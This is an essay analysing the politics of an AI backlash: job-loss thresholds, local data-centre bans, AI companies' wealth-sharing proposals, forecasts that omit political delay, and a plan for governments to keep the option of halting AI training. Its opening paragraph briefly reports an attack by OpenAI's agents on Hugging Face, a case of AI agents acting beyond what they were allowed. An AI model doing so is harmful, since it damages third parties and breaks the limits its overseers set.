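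A serious security incident may not have produced much outrage either. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the research group AI Futures Project, claimed that most people never heard about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that most who did dismissed it as hype. The reader cited no survey. Miller's deadline is still 16 years away, so none of this evidence refutes him.

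### Does a real backlash need mass unemployment?

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political economist Andrew Hall (2026), argued in May that Americans were anxious about AI but had not begun a real backlash, which for him includes demands for punitive policies. In an April Fox News poll, at most 1% of people named AI as the country's most important issue. Hall also collected three years of state AI bills. The ones about work were modest, and mostly limited how employers could use software to monitor, hire or fire people. When pollsters asked about specific economic rules, Democrats wanted much more intervention than Republicans did.

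Hall's explanation is that AI had not yet cost many people their jobs. Recent graduates have a slightly higher unemployment rate than other workers, but the gap dates from late 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly.

Hall predicted that the real backlash would start if unemployment rose by at least two percentage points and people had a clear story blaming AI. Recent estimates suggest that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary and that the estimates come from ordinary recessions, when output also falls. The estimates also only indicate when unemployment would change the result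 of a presidential election, and people may start to organise well before or long after that point.

The anger could spread far beyond the unemployed. Hall cites research showing that people judge the economy by how others like them are doing, so a nurse with a secure job might change her vote because her son can't find his first job. He also expects a boom to make the anger worse, because the rich would be getting richer, whereas in the 1930s they lost money too. A clear story about automation might matter less than he thinks, however, since reading about automation did not change workers' policy views in Baobao Zhang's experiments.

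Events soon tested Hall's claim that politicians had no radical agenda. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported in August that Chuck Gray had won the Republican primary for Wyoming's open House seat after calling for a federal ban on data centres. In Michigan, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed called for state and federal moratoria days before winning his Senate primary. An August memo by Republican strategists, quoted in McDowell News' *Data center politics*, warned that if Senator Jon Husted lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". Husted lost, and voters approved nearly every local data centre restriction on the ballot.

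Both parties made these concrete and sometimes punitive demands before any mass job losses. Hall could reply that the movement is about land, water and electricity. He suggested this in May, citing the view that opponents mainly objected to having a data centre nearby, and the reasons people gave in the August survey support him. But if he leaves out data centres, his prediction no longer covers the part of the industry that voters can most easily obstruct. A backlash over jobs may still need something like his two points.

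In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes much further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. McGuire reasons that AI capabilities double about every four months and will therefore be 250 times greater by then, after eight doublings in 32 months. But a model that can complete a task 250 times as long isn't necessarily 250 times as disruptive, and voters had other worries in 2026 even as AI improved quickly.

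### The developers' offers

AI companies have started to propose ways of sharing their gains before anyone forces them to. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on 6 April 2026, proposes taxes on automated labour, a national wealth fund financed partly by AI companies, trials of a 32-hour week, and safety nets that expand automatically (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder adds that the fund would pay citizens directly, workers would keep their full pay in the shorter week, and the government would raise taxes on top earners' capital gains and on corporate income from AI. The paper also calls for faster development of the electric grid, which would help OpenAI power its data centres (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026).

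Anthropic published its own ideas in October 2025. Hall says they include sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and an Automation Adjustment Assistance programme modelled on the one for workers displaced by trade. The trade programme is a discouraging model because it reached few of the people who lost their jobs to Chinese imports.

A wealth fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $120 a year. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $100 trillion.

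Few of these offers are concessions yet, because the companies have mostly recommended government action and given up little themselves. A company risks little by recommending a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass, so its lobbying would be better evidence of what it wants. Brookings reports that technology leaders are putting tens of millions of dollars into political groups to influence AI policy.

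Hall thinks the offers can't work even if the companies are sincere. He argues that major American social contracts came out of conflict. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist senator Huey Long was demanding something more radical. Hall compares the companies' proposals to a settlement offered before negotiations have begun, because the people who would lose their jobs haven't organised and nobody can accept on their behalf. If unemployment did rise sharply, he expects people to demand far more, such as bans on AI in whole industries or a right for workers to veto automation.

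His history leaves out Imperial Germany, whose rulers designed a welfare state themselves and kept power while facing a strong labour movement. Concessions designed by rulers can therefore last without a negotiated settlement. But AI companies do not yet face a labour movement that strong, and automation might remove that threat.

The best argument for making offers now is that the public can still enforce them. Hall himself says that governments in a crisis use whatever ideas are available, which is a reason to draft good ones early. A company that has publicly endorsed a tax on AI profits will find it more awkward to oppose one later. McGuire warns from the industry's side that unless the gains reach more people, the backlash will grow until it overwhelms any permissive policy.

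Hall prefers "self-activating triggers", under which companies would commit to sharing profits only if measured unemployment passed a set level. OpenAI's automatic safety nets use much the same idea, so Hall and OpenAI are closer than his criticism suggests. American unemployment insurance already uses a version of it, automatically extending benefits in states with high unemployment.

Suppose Congress passed a law that raised taxes on AI companies whenever unemployment stayed two points above its recent low for three months. The companies would owe the money even if they no longer wanted to share it, and they would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law to avoid paying. But the tax could also take effect when something other than AI, such as an oil crisis, raised unemployment. If the law instead required proof that AI had caused the unemployment, the companies could dispute the proof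 for years. Partly for this reason, Hall wants them to publish data on how people use AI, though they would then be supplying the evidence used to determine what they owe.

### How forecasters handle politics

Some of the best-known AI forecasts deliberately leave out politics. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, but it was unclear whether these dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The August update made all the forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which the group thinks is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

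That is a reasonable choice, but many people will read the dates as plain predictions. A simple version of the model shows how much politics could matter. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, as he estimates, this takes

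5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which leads from August 2026 to about May 2028. If a shortage of data centres or new rules stretched the doubling time to seven months, it would take about 30 months and the date would move to early 2029. A complete halt of two weeks would move it by only two weeks.

The group does give the public some attention. It has been grading *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario from 2025, and reports that its biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, because the survey it had chosen showed no increase. The group still thinks AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonders whether it picked the wrong measure. A commenter replied that the group mostly hears from people who already care about AI.

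Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did assign probabilities to political risks. They entered the same contest as Miller, and Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time. They estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. Five of the steps concern events that could derail progress.

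| What could derail progress | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself, for example its own warnings | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |
| All five together | 38% |

They expected the risk of regulation to rise steeply as AGI approached, because people would fear for their jobs and there might be "massive social anxiety and unrest". But their total is low mainly because they were pessimistic about software, robots and the cost of computing. Without any of the five derailments, it would still be only about 1%. Those technical estimates date from early 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.

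Someone who disagrees with them about the technology can still use their political estimates. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 60% chance of being technically possible by 2043 could multiply by 0.7 for regulation and get 42%, or apply all five factors and get about 23%. The same adjustment would be wrong for 2028. A two-year delay would invalidate a forecast for 2028 and might not affect one for 2043, but governments also have less time to impose a delay before 2028.

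Other forecasters discuss backlash qualitatively. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes it among the conditions that could bring another "AI winter", a long period of slow progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how accidents, backlash and regulation can reinforce one another, which makes it risky to multiply their separate probabilities.

Jedlička criticises the assumption of "no external disruptions", apart from limited resources, in a 2025 model of AI improving itself. He calls an upheaval caused by the mere expectation of advanced AI a "social singularity". Forecasts of AGI could alarm enough people to prevent it. He recommends planning for several branching futures, because upheavals usually surprise even the people who take part in them. A forecaster could do this by publishing a date based on technical progress alone, together with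 the chance that politics will delay AGI by, say, more than a year.

### Could the backlash come too late?

American elections run on a fixed calendar. Trump can veto national laws until January 2029, and Kokotajlo estimates that the automated coder will arrive about eight months before then. His colleague Lifland's date of mid-2030 would give a new president about 18 months to act before the milestone. Whether the next presidential election comes before or after the milestone therefore depends on whose forecast is closer. State governments can act sooner, but they can't negotiate with China or control the trade in chips.

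Voters may also want different things by then. According to The Week, a general halt on construction was unlikely because too many officials want a share of the money. Some of their constituents want a share too. Levy reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that union members answer complaints about data centres at crowded council meetings more often than technology executives do. Jedlička imagines people siding with the industry because their income depends on it, and these union members, who probably expect to build the sites, are an early example.

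Developers who fail to build in one town can try another, as Clayco did after St Charles. Moving abroad is slower and more expensive, but foreign competitors are already there. The August update cites an analysis that puts Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones, but says the real gap is probably larger. If the United States alone stopped for a year, Chinese developers might catch up, though they have only about 12% of the world's AI computing power by the same group's estimate. *From AGI to ASI* identifies economic and military competition as the main pressure against slowing down alone.

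### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Even if the public is united, the government might no longer be able to do what it asks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how this could happen. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development even if they don't use it now.

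In outline, his plan would have governments prohibit training that uses more than a set amount of computing power. They would also gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as factories made them, and restrict research that made dangerous models easier to train. Each country would let others check that it was complying. Barnett then lists developments that would undermine the plan and rates how easily governments could undo them.

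| Almost impossible to undo | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Spread of untracked chips | Lobbying by AI companies |
| Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model | Society's dependence on AI | Refusal to allow inspections |
| Release of such a model | A more divided world | Lack of enforcement |

Public pressure mainly affects the right-hand column. Angry voters can overcome a lobby or force a government to negotiate, but they can't undo the discovery of a better training method. If a backlash came late, governments might therefore want to restrain AI but no longer be able to.

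Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. After three years at the slow rate, about 3,700 chips could train it in the same time, and inspectors might still find them. At the fast rate, one chip would be enough. The range is so wide that nobody can say when the plan would fail, and Barnett concedes that there is no clear point of no return. He concludes that governments should act early, though a sceptic could reply that this argument would justify acting at almost any time.

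Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The files for the largest openly available models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore emphasizes preventing anyone from building dangerous models. But his definition of "dangerous" is broad enough to include models that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, so people could disagree about whether companies have already built a dangerous model.

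Restraint would become harder every year as firms, armies and ordinary users came to rely on AI. Barnett would make it easier by letting people keep using existing safe models. He also expects AI companies to grow more influential, and cites a report that one company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

The present backlash does little to help his plan and could hinder it. He wants chips in a few large data centres that governments can easily watch, but many of the new local bans apply only to large sites. If each chip uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, a site just under Ohio's usual 25-megawatt limit could hold roughly 12,000 to 17,000 chips. Barnett says training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Such a ban might therefore spread chips across smaller sites without making frontier models much harder to build.

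### Would disruption make AI less dangerous?

Delay could help if people used the time well. Barnett's plan depends on tools for checking what chips are doing, which are still prototypes and demonstrations. Miller wanted decades to find out whether anyone can make AGI safe. But a halt on data centres wouldn't stop researchers from making training more efficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year halt the existing chips could do training that would have taken nine times as many chips before it. Companies could advance quickly once construction resumed, perhaps with no better safety methods than they had before the halt.

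If the delay affected only the United States, it could also move the most advanced work to a country with weaker safeguards. McGuire argues that denying China American chips and chip-making equipment would prevent this by giving the United States enough of a lead to regulate safely. Barnett also supports controls on chip-making equipment, but his plan eventually needs China to accept inspections. Rivalry doesn't rule that out, since the Soviet Union agreed to American inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But China's agreement would be much harder to get if American voters supported restraint mainly as a way to beat China.

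Unrest could also strengthen a leader who wants to use AI against his opponents. Hall quotes Roosevelt's 1944 warning that people who are hungry and out of work are "the stuff of which dictatorships are made". Displaced workers in Europe have already moved towards the radical right, and riots would give any government a reason to use tools it already has. McGuire points out that American agencies can buy location, payment and browsing records without a warrant, and that AI now makes it cheap to analyse them for the whole population. Jedlička adds that a failed uprising can entrench the existing order for decades. A leader who came to power through unrest might slow civilian use of AI while expanding police use more quickly.

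Disorder would especially hamper the officials who regulate AI. Barnett's plan needs customs officers to catch smuggled chips, engineers to inspect data centres and diplomats to negotiate with China. A government struggling to control its own cities would have few of them to spare. A war with China would make talks impossible and give both sides a reason to build more powerful systems. McGuire and Hall fear that a government will pass hasty laws if it waits for a crisis, and McGuire thinks these laws could hurt American competitiveness without protecting anyone.

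The New Deal is the best counterexample, because unrest pushed a government into lasting reforms. But Roosevelt had won an election and led a working administration, and his advisers could turn the pressure into laws. A peaceful national movement for chip tracking and inspections could do something similar for Barnett's plan. Riots over lost jobs would put more pressure on the government, but most rioters would probably demand work or money, which a government could provide while AI development continued.
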